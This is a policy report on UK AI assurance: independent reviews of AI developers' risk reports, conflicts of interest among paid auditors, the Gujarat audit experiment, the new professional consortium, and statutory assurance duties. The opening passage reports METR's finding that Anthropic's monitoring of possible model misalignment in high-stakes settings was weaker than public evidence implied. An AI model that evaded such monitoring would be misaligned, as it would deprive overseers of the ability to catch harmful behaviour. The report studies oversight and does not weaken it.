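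METR reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

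Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. The fuller documents were enough to lower their opinion of a safeguard without any new tests. Someone with only the public version could not have known that it was too favourable. This is one case, so it doesn't establish how often companies' public documents are too favourable.

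Giving assessors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. A METR team began to receive "employee-like access" to Anthropic in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

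METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was well informed, but readers could not check many of its reasons.

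Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so a verdict published without evidence depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. If assessors publish the evidence, outside scientists can form their own views and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly assessors. Anthropic argues that some information should stay secret because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

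Assessors can at least say how much a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access in that project let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. A British firm auditing a CV-screening tool could include a similar statement with almost no extra work.

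### Why a paid assessor may be lenient

An assessor with full access may still decide not to report what it finds. Suppose a firm charges a developer £20,000 a year for a bias audit and hopes for four more years of work, worth £80,000. If an unfavourable report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, issuing one costs the firm £32,000 in expected fees.

A false pass costs the firm money only if somebody discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the penalty, including damage to the firm's reputation, would have to exceed £1.6 million to make dishonesty unprofitable. If the chance is 20%, £160,000 would be enough. Many assessors would report honestly anyway, even though they can lose money by doing so. Firms that certify building products, including products used on Grenfell Tower, have had the same conflict of interest.

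A company that chooses its own assessor can also get a misleading result even if every assessor is honest. For example, if a tool passes 40% of group A and 30% of group B, its impact ratio is 0.75. An audit of 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B has about a 24% probability of estimating the ratio at 0.80 or higher by chance. If the company commissions five audits, each on a different batch of applicants, it has about a 75% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.76⁵ = 0.75). It can then publish only that audit.

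### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effect of changing these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the environmental regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

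The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure the researchers called back-checking.
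- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than skill or character.

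The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a typical plant's distance from the average. The researchers' own teams measured emissions in both groups, so this result did not depend on the auditors' honesty. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to lose, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

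The experiment is one of the few studies of any kind of assurance to measure how a change in the rules affected harm. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might have achieved little without the back-checks.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

The improvement in honesty would probably carry over to narrow audits, because a second assessor can check the results. Just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney against a numerical pollution limit, a second assessor can recalculate the pass rates for men and women from the employer's records. This should be easier than checking a chimney, because stored records, unlike emissions, don't change from day to day.

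Back-checks would work less well where the criteria are unsettled. Without falsifying anything, a lenient assessor of a CV-screening tool can compare how many men and women passed the cut-off when the larger gap is in who got the job, or choose the months with the best figures. Another assessor repeating the calculation would find no error. Cotra describes a more extreme version of this problem among the leading AI companies, whose safety claims are often too imprecise to verify or disprove.

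Random assignment and pooled fees would still remove much of the assessor's motive to make choices that favour the client. They may matter more for AI than for pollution, since an assessor with more discretion has more ways to please a client. Back-checks would be more useful if a written protocol fixed the measure and the period before the assessor saw any results, but somebody would have to decide what the protocol contains.

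The fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI assurance in the UK, because Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant. An assessor of a CV-screening tool in the UK normally reports to its client, which may not act on the findings. In that case, more honest audits would give the client better information without helping the applicants.

Gujarat's plants also had to be audited, whereas a British developer that didn't want a strict, randomly assigned assessor could usually decline an audit. Pooled fees and random assignment would therefore work only if the law required audits or customers refused to buy without them. The improvement might also be smaller than in Gujarat because British assessors may be more honest to begin with. Nobody seems to have measured this by repeating a random sample of their audits.

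### Changing who pays and who chooses

The simplest way for an assessor to avoid a conflict of interest over fees is to charge none, though it still needs the company's cooperation for future assessments. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. But Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

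Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic allows. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its findings are biased. METR has also published unwelcome findings. After reviewing the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

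Charities are unlikely to fund ordinary AI assurance, so developers could pay into a pool in proportion to their sales, and the pool would pay assessors a fixed fee. Too low a fee would encourage hurried work, and too high a fee would put small developers at a disadvantage. A fixed fee also gives assessors a reason to do as little as possible unless someone checks their work.

A regulator could assign the assessors. Most English councils have used a similar system for their accounts, in which a central body, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chooses the auditor and sets the fee. That did not guarantee enough auditors, and only five of 467 local audits for the 2022–23 financial year were complete by the September deadline. AI assessors are also scarce, and they are less interchangeable than accountants because someone who can test a CV-screening tool may know nothing about medical imaging.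 Developers would also object, because an assessor they did not choose would have access to their training data and might work for a competitor the following month.

Another approach is to make assessors liable for careless work. A job applicant rejected because an assessor missed a fault might currently struggle to sue the assessor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on its accounts to buy shares, and a court might reason similarly about AI assessors. A wider duty would make a false pass more expensive for assessors, but they could respond by filling their reports with caveats or refusing difficult work. Negligence would also be hard to prove while competent assessors disagree about the right test. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established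 best practice.

Publishing every report would stop developers from commissioning several audits and showing customers only the best one. But some developers would then commission none, or would give the assessor less information. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want a waiting period before auditors can work for developers or developers' staff can become auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

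Random back-checks would be a cheap first step, because clients could still choose and pay their assessors. If a bias audit costs £20,000 and repeating it from stored records costs £5,000, checking one audit in five would add an average of £1,000, or 5%, to the price. The developer and the employer would have to keep the records and the tool version that the first assessor examined, and let a second firm see them.

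## The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium and the attempt to create a profession

The British government has left clients free to choose and pay their own assessors, and is trying to improve the assessors instead. It has asked the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the foundations of a profession so that, for example, an employer can find a competent and honest auditor for its CV-screening tool. The Consortium has no power to make anyone join a profession or to stop anyone selling AI assurance.

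### Members and outputs

DSIT convened the Consortium and BCS leads it. The chair is Emma McGuigan, a technologist and a fellow of BCS, and the vice-chair is BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn. BCS lists eight founding members:

- BCS itself
- UKAS, the accreditation service
- BSI, the standards body
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute, the professional body for quality managers
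- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society
- Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, as an independent expert
- Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, as an independent expert

The Consortium also has observers, whom BCS does not name, and an Industry Advisory Group led by techUK. It divides its work into five workstreams, each with output due by the end of the first year.

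| Workstream | What it has to work out | Output due in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | What someone needs to know and be able to do | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | How practitioners should behave, and how they can show that they do | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
| Information access | What assessors need to see for each type of work | Requirements on information access |
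| Data standards and international interoperability | How British practice fits with that of the EU, the US and others | Recommendations on data standards and on making the framework usable abroad |
| Building the profession | How the profession should grow and gain formal recognition | A vision paper and recommendations |

The second workstream is due to produce a process for registration, but not a working register. The fifth still has to consider whether practitioners should be registered or certified. The UK government's roadmap describes certification as a way for people to develop expertise in a subject, and registration as an assessment of the skills and experience they already have against a professional standard. techUK expects certification to begin with AI auditors because auditing is the most mature part of the market.

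### Progress by December 2026

The Consortium does not appear to have published any of the five outputs by early December 2026. The programme for techUK's "One year on" meeting about the roadmap, held on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the map of information access as under way. One session was to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience, so a draft probably existed by then. Two months later, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) said only that the Consortium "is driving work on the profession".

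The Consortium may still be on schedule. The government announced it on 9 June, but Penketh of BCS described it as launching in July, in the week the prime minister abolished DSIT. If its year began then, the outputs are due in July 2027.

DSIT's abolition left BCS in charge of the work but removed the department that had promised to support it. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that in August the MP Chi Onwurah was still trying to get ministers to confirm where DSIT's teams had gone. Another sign has since emerged that BIST, the enlarged business department, has taken over assurance. The National Physical Laboratory invited Catherine Page, BIST's deputy director for AI adoption policy, to give the government's speech at the launch of the laboratory's new AI centre in November.

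BIST could promote a register to private employers. If the government wanted public bodies to hire only registered assessors, it would probably also need the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for the public sector's use of AI. The government has also lost Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led its work on AI assurance and is now director of AI assurance at Frontier Economics, a consultancy.

### From a code of ethics to better audits

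The framework describes the skills of a competent assessor, the code sets standards for honest conduct, and a register lists the people who meet both. The plan depends on employers hiring from the register, so that unregistered assessors have to improve or lose business and the quality of audits rises.

Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, compared AI assurance with medicine, law, architecture and engineering in a speech reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). She argued that societies create professional structures after learning, "sometimes painfully", what happens when nobody tests expertise. She also conceded that the field is still emerging and that people in it use its central term in slightly different ways.

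The skills framework is hard to write because AI auditors need different skills for different jobs. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge of AI. All auditors need to be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms mostly trained their own staff, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

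A register with a single category of "AI auditor" would therefore mislead the employer that uses the CV-screening tool. The employer might hire an expert in company policies who could not calculate the margin of error on a pass rate. The register would have to list auditors by specialism, and somebody would have to examine candidates in each one.

How much the register tells an employer then depends on how hard it is for a bad assessor to get onto it. Suppose 60% of the people who sell bias audits are competent. If registration requires only a signature on the code and a list of relevant jobs, perhaps 90% of the competent assessors and 60% of the incompetent ones could register. If they all did, the proportion of registered assessors who were competent would be:

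(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 69%

An employer that chose an assessor from the register would do only slightly better than one that chose at random. If applicants instead had to find a gap that an examiner had planted in a set of hiring records, and only 20% of the incompetent assessors could do it, the proportion of registered assessors who were competent would rise to 0.54 / 0.62, or 87%.

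Low uptake would weaken even a strict register. If only a fifth of the people who could pass the test applied, 87% of those on the register would still be competent, but so would 56% of those not on it. That second figure would be only 16% if everyone who could pass had registered. With low uptake, employers would have little reason to avoid unregistered assessors, who would therefore have little reason to apply.

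In a survey that Logan described, four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. This is some evidence that practitioners would welcome recognition, but BCS members had already chosen to join a professional body. The survey also does not show that employers would pay more for a registered assessor.

The weakest step in this reasoning is the assumption that employers want the most accurate audit. An employer that suspects its tool is unfair may prefer an assessor who asks fewer questions. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest when their incentives changed. Registering them would have achieved little unless the register's rules had also changed those incentives.

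A code of ethics could do some of that. BCS says the second workstream will set standards for independence, accountability and behaviour. The code could require assessors to disclose how much of their income comes from the client, or forbid them to accept a fee that depends on the result. It could also require them to state in every report anything they asked to see but were refused.

Some evidence on voluntary registers like this should be available before the Consortium finishes. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, has opened applications for a register of firms and practitioners who check companies' sustainability reports. It will publish the register in March 2027, according to Business Quarter's *FRC opens sustainability assurance provider register* (2026). Registration is also voluntary, but a regulator is running this register from the start.

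### Being struck off a voluntary register

The bodies that discipline members of the four professions in Logan's speech have very different powers. In each case, Parliament or the Crown has reserved something for members in good standing, and what is reserved determines how much a person loses by being struck off.

| Occupation | What a person struck off in the UK loses | What they can still do |
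|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The right to practise medicine as a doctor, including prescribing | Work outside medicine |
| Solicitor | The title, and the right to carry out reserved work such as conducting litigation | Give general legal advice |
| Architect | The right to use the title "architect" in business | Design buildings |
| Chartered engineer | The chartered title | Most engineering work |
| AI assessor on a voluntary register | The listing | Audit AI systems and use the title "AI auditor" |

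An AI assessor who was struck off the register could keep auditing the same CV-screening tool for the same client the next day. The penalty would be lost business, which would be large if customers insisted on registration and close to nothing if they had never heard of the register. A chartered accountant who signed a dishonest AI audit might also face disciplinary action from ICAEW, which says its own code covers similar principles of independence and competence.

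Few cases might reach a disciplinary panel. Clients see the audit reports, but a client that wanted a favourable report is unlikely to complain about getting one. The women the tool rejected have a reason to complain, but they will probably never see the report or learn the assessor's name. If the register accepted complaints only from clients, most would be about late work and high fees.

Even if someone complained, the panel would need a standard to judge the assessor against. It could discipline an assessor who invented data or concealed a payment, but would struggle to discipline one who chose the most favourable of several defensible measures. Disciplinary hearings also cost money, and a register funded by its members' fees has a reason to avoid expelling them.

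A voluntary register is still useful. It gives employers a list to start from and honest assessors a rule to cite when a client asks them to soften a finding. But it can exclude bad assessors only if customers refuse to hire anyone who isn't on it. Buckley, writing about essential services such as energy and water, describes skills, certification and standards as one system and procurement, insurance, incident reporting and liability as another, and argues that progress in each strengthens the other. The Consortium's remit mostly covers the first system.

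Government purchasing is the most obvious source of demand. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for assurance in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. UKAS would certify the firms that met them, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to hire from. They acknowledge that this would take the Institute beyond its current job and need a political decision. Their scheme would certify firms, whereas the Consortium is starting with individuals, but a public buyer could require both.

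### The UK Cyber Security Council as a model

The government's model for professionalising AI assurance is the UK Cyber Security Council, which was set up to deal with much the same problems in cyber security: no common professional standards, little public awareness of the careers available and a lack of diversity. The Council has written a standard of competence and commitment for the whole field and described the specialisms within it. Employers can use these to see what a good professional should be able to do and to find someone with a particular skill.

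The Council is a permanent body whose royal charter allows it to award chartered status, whereas the Consortium has a one-year term and nobody has said who would keep its register afterwards. Cyber security also had an older market in which buyers knew roughly what they wanted. A company that hires someone to break into its network can see whether they got in, but an employer that commissions a bias audit has no simple way to check the result.

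The Council's titles matter most where a customer requires them. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, requires testers to hold them when testing government systems under its CHECK scheme. AI assurance does not yet have a customer with an equivalent requirement.

The UK government recommends the Council as a model without saying how many people hold its titles, what share of the workforce they make up or how many employers ask for them. Those figures would help to show whether a voluntary title spreads without a scheme like CHECK to create demand for it. Finding out whether titled professionals do better work would take a separate study, in which titled and untitled testers examined the same systems and someone counted the weaknesses each group found. DSIT could have commissioned such a study before copying the model, and the Consortium could still run a small one with AI auditors.

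### Who has a seat

Most of the founding members stand to gain from a larger market for AI assurance. BSI's group sells certificates, UKAS charges for accreditation, and the Chartered Quality Institute runs a register of management system auditors. BCS sells qualifications in AI and awards chartered status to IT professionals. It has also recommended that AI practitioners be required to register professionally, and ideally to be chartered. BCS said its own recommendations featured throughout the government's 2025 roadmap.

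The two independent experts have ties to other members. Both are fellows of BCS, and Hall is also NPL's strategic adviser for AI. Leon Smith is deputy chair of the UK's national committee on AI standards and runs a company that helps AI providers comply with the EU's AI Act. These links make agreement among the eight members weaker evidence than agreement among eight unconnected ones, though they are hard to avoid in a small field and do not suggest that either expert will act improperly.

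Leon Smith also chairs the AIQI Consortium, a separate international group that promotes standards, testing, certification and accreditation for AI. The government wants the British consortium to work closely with it. This could help British assessors get their qualifications recognised abroad, though an endorsement from AIQI would have little independence because Smith has a role in both groups.

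No trade union, regulator or organisation of people affected by AI is a founding member. Some may be observers, but observers do not usually make decisions. Without these groups as members, the Consortium misses useful advice. A union that represents recruiters could explain why staff stop looking at applicants below the cut-off. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could say what a bias audit must contain for the Commission to take the result seriously as evidence. Regulators might still prefer to stay outside, since they may one day have to judge the profession that the Consortium creates.

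The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only member whose main purpose is to examine how AI affects the public. Lara Groves, a senior researcher there, said at the launch that the Institute looked forward to "driving the workstream initiatives as a core member", according to BCS. Membership lets the Institute read drafts, recruit allies and object while the drafts can still be changed. It could also resign publicly, which would embarrass the other members.

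The Institute's seat on the Consortium does not give it control over the result. BCS's descriptions of the Consortium mention no veto, voting rules or right to publish a dissenting opinion. The Institute can report its research on people whom AI systems have treated badly, but those people did not choose it to speak for them and cannot replace it if they dislike the compromise it accepts. The Institute also supports the basic plan. Groves said its research had found that a professionalised sector would help developers and deployers show that they are trustworthy. People who think the whole approach is mistaken have no representative in the Consortium.

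### The charge of capture

Critics of bodies like the Consortium argue that companies end up controlling the organisations that are supposed to discipline them. The most extensive case for this is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the non-profit MSI Integrity, which had spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives. In these initiatives, companies, charities and sometimes governments jointly set industry standards, for example on working conditions or mining. MSI Integrity reviewed 40 initiatives and concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from human rights abuses or giving victims a remedy.

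According to the review, such initiatives rarely put the people they were meant to protect in charge. Companies could threaten to leave, so the standards tended to be ones that companies would accept. The initiatives also relied on weak methods of finding abuses, and governments and consumers could assume from their existence that somebody was already dealing with the problem. MSI Integrity still considered them useful for learning and for building trust between companies and their critics, as long as nobody treated them as a substitute for regulation.

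The comparison with the Consortium is imperfect. Most of the 40 initiatives set rules for companies that might abuse people, whereas the Consortium is setting rules for assessors. Its core members are mostly professional and technical bodies, and the AI companies are in a separate advisory group. The review also could not show what would have happened without the initiatives, which often formed in industries where governments had already failed. Some agreements have done better than most, such as those on factory safety in Bangladesh, in which trade unions shared control with the brands and could enforce the brands' promises.

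Industry is most likely to capture the workstream on information access. At the launch, techUK's Sue Daley said the advisory group would help ensure the workstreams were "grounded in how industry operates today". That is sensible for the workstream on skills, but current practice is the problem for information access, because companies often withhold what assessors need. Developers of CV-screening tools, for example, have an interest in requirements that stop at documents and a few test queries. Their advice is still useful because they know which records exist and which requests would expose personal data.

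The Consortium also has conflicting purposes. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* says the Consortium will "advocate for the AI assurance profession and its adoption" as well as write its rules. A strict entry test would keep the register short for years, which would be awkward for a body whose success people measure by growth.

There is also a good argument for the consortium. Government officials don't know enough about AI assurance to write these rules alone, as DSIT found when it consulted on AI Management Essentials, the questionnaire it later abandoned. A group that includes UKAS and BSI can find out early whether anyone could accredit or teach what it proposes. And if BCS, the Chartered Quality Institute and the accountants each launched their own register, employers would have to decide which to trust before choosing an assessor.

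The government could have gained the benefits of expertise and agreement from a broader membership too. It could also limit the damage from capture by publishing drafts for comment and recording why the Consortium rejected any comments. When the outputs appear, readers can check for provisions that paying clients would be unlikely to request, such as a right for rejected applicants to complain about an assessor or a duty to publish disciplinary decisions. If the code contains them, the charge of capture will be harder to defend.

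### The Centre for AI Measurement and the Innovation Fund

The government has put far more identifiable money into measuring AI than into the Consortium. DSIT's contract *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), signed in January 2026, pays NPL £10.5 million excluding VAT to run a centre of that name from April 2026 to March 2030. The Centre will research how to test AI systems, particularly highly capable ones. It will also help companies develop and check new assurance products, and spread knowledge among assessors.

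This contract seems to account for nearly all of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. NPL called the Centre "a cornerstone" of the fund when it announced the project, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the Centre is part of the fund. If the fund pays the whole price before VAT, £500,000 is left for everyone else. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the fund. The government may have found additional money, but it has not explained how the two sums relate.

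The fund's first round of applications was due in spring 2026 but does not appear to have taken place by early December. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, listed the fund as active in July without mentioning a call for applications. NPL promised that guests at the Centre's launch on 10 November would hear about "future funding and support opportunities", so NPL may distribute some of the money itself.

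DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. That is plausible, because NPL is the national authority on measurement. However, a small firm with a new way of testing hiring tools has so far had no chance to apply for a fund that the government advertised as a source of novel methods.

The Centre could still do a lot for the profession by providing the practical exam that the strict register described above needs. NPL could build the exam from hiring records in which it knows the true gap between men and women, and use the same records to spot-check registered assessors in later years. The published contract notice does not require anything so specific. Its performance indicators include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total, and NPL could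 meet both without changing how assessors test tools.

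## Who has to obtain assurance, and who chooses to

The UK has no general law that requires organisations to assess their AI. Several narrower rules require some form of assurance, mostly in fields where a failure could kill someone or cause a bank to collapse. Elsewhere, assurance happens only if the developer or deployer wants it, or if a customer, insurer or investor requires it.

### What UK rules require

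| Rule | Who must comply | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | The organisation itself, and the data protection regulator if it investigates | A fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Makers of software with a medical purpose | The maker for the lowest-risk devices, and an outside body for the rest | The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can stop sales or prosecute |
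| NHS digital clinical safety standards | Makers of health software and the NHS organisations that use it | Each organisation's clinical safety officer | The maker may lose the contract, but there is no set fine |
| Model risk principles for banks | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Staff who did not develop the model, under the eye of the banking supervisor | The supervisor can demand repairs, order an outside review or require more capital |
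| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies that want to put self-driving vehicles on British roads | The government | The government can refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | The department and the Government Digital Service | No penalty |

Only the data protection rule is likely to apply to a private employer with a CV-screening tool. Before it starts scoring applicants, the employer has to describe what it will do with their data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to them and set out how it will reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator first. Otherwise it can write the assessment itself and keep it on file without publishing it. The employer could mention the risk of sex discrimination and promise that recruiters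 will review the scores, without comparing the pass rates of men and women.

Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's impact assessment was deficient, and it had never tried to verify that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force. The duty therefore has some effect, but in this case a member of the public, Ed Bridges, had to go to court to enforce it.

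Medical devices are the main area where the UK already requires third-party assurance of software. A company that sells software to detect cancer in scans, for example, must normally submit its evidence to an approved body, an organisation the MHRA has judged competent to assess devices. The company pays the approved body, so the conflict of interest remains, although the MHRA supervises both.

The NHS standards also place a duty on the hospital. DCB0129 applies to the software's maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each must keep a hazard log and prepare a clinical safety case, which a suitably trained clinician must approve. Software that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another with different staff and equipment, and the hospital's safety case addresses this risk, which a product certificate cannot. But the clinicians usually work for the organisations whose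 safety cases they approve.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles since May 2024. A bank must list its models, including AI models, rank them by risk and make a senior manager responsible for them. Each model must be validated by people who did not develop it, though they can work for the same bank. The principles mainly protect the bank's soundness, so a model that predicts defaults accurately could pass validation even if its errors fell mostly on one group of borrowers.

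The Automated Vehicles Act goes furthest. Its safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and a named company stays responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information can be a crime. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly officials will apply it.

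The transparency standard is much weaker. Departments have to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government made this mandatory for departments in February 2024, but through policy, not law. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. They have published more since, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of tools that qualify.

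Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks these protections are inadequate even when taken together. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists among their weaknesses a lack of transparency, the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm and the limits of human oversight. An impact assessment that only the company reads does little to address any of these.

### Why companies ask for assurance anyway

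Companies that pay for assurance voluntarily mostly want to protect their reputations, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the department's first analysis of the market. Demand is strongest in sectors where companies already worry about risk, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, also says demand is growing as more companies use AI and need it to meet standards of good governance. Its members can already hold firms to account for how their AI systems operate. Some British buyers look to foreign rules, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools, when deciding what assurance to ask for.

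Many business leaders don't know what kinds of assurance they could ask for. In a survey of 1,347 of them for DSIT, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British regulations.

A customer has the most influence just before it signs a contract. A large employer could require the developer of a CV-screening tool to supply a yearly bias audit, give notice of changes to the model and accept cancellation if the gap in results between men and women exceeds an agreed limit. A company with 30 staff usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, but it would benefit too if the developer improved the tool for everyone.

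The government buys enough software to set assurance requirements for much of the market. DSIT abandoned its plan to do this through AI Management Essentials, but individual public bodies can still write their own requirements.

Insurers can charge employers less for cover if their AI tools have been audited. Suppose a discrimination claim costs an employer £100,000 on average, and an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a claim at 6% with an unaudited tool and 3% with an audited one. The expected yearly cost falls from £6,000 to £3,000, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to £3,000. That would not persuade one employer to pay £20,000 for an audit. But if the developer commissioned a single audit that insurers accepted for ten customers, the discounts could total £30,000, which is more than the audit would cost.

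This market is at an early stage. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI that performs worse than expected, and it assesses the AI before agreeing to cover it. Insurers can also protect themselves by excluding AI from a policy, which does not make the AI safer. And preventing harm saves them money only if the harm would have led to a claim, which it would not if, for example, a woman never learned that software had rejected her unfairly.

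Investors have better access than customers, because a company that needs money will usually open its records to them. They can make an audit a condition of funding, and major shareholders can replace managers who ignore the results. But an investor is mainly protecting the value of the company, and one that hopes to sell its stake next year may prefer not to look for harms, since they don't reduce that value until someone discovers them.

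### When a certificate tells buyers something

Customers, insurers and investors have trouble telling good systems from bad ones. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the CV-screening tools on sale are good and worth £50,000 a year to an employer, and the other half are bad and worth £10,000. An employer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £30,000. If a good tool costs £35,000 a year to supply, its developer will leave the market or lower the tool's quality. Once employers realise that only bad tools remain, they will pay no more than £10,000.

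A certificate can prevent this, but only if it costs good sellers less than bad ones. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn something about job applicants' ability from a qualification if able people find it easier to get. Suppose each attempt at a yearly certificate costs £10,000, and a good tool always passes. The developer of a good tool can charge £50,000, pay for the certificate and still cover its other costs.

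The developer of a bad tool could also charge £50,000 instead of £10,000 if it got the certificate, so it would be willing to spend up to £40,000 on trying. If a bad tool passes each attempt with probability *q*, and the developer can keep trying without anyone knowing about the failures, it should expect to need 1/*q* attempts. The certificate will keep the bad tool out if:

£10,000 / *q* > £40,000

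So *q* has to be below 25%. If a bad tool passed 80% of the time, its developer would expect to spend only £12,500, and nearly every seller would get a certificate. Employers would then learn almost nothing from a certificate and go back to offering £30,000.

Raising the price of the certificate is a poor way to deter sellers of bad tools. At £16,000 an attempt, they would stay out even if their tool had a 39% chance of passing, but the developer of a good tool would be left with £34,000 and make a loss. It would be better to make the test harder for bad tools to pass and to publish every failure, so that repeated attempts damage a seller's reputation.

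By the same reasoning, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that a tool is fair, because a well-organised developer would pay about as much for certification whether its tool was fair or not. The certificate can still distinguish well-organised companies from disorganised ones.

### The systems that volunteers leave out

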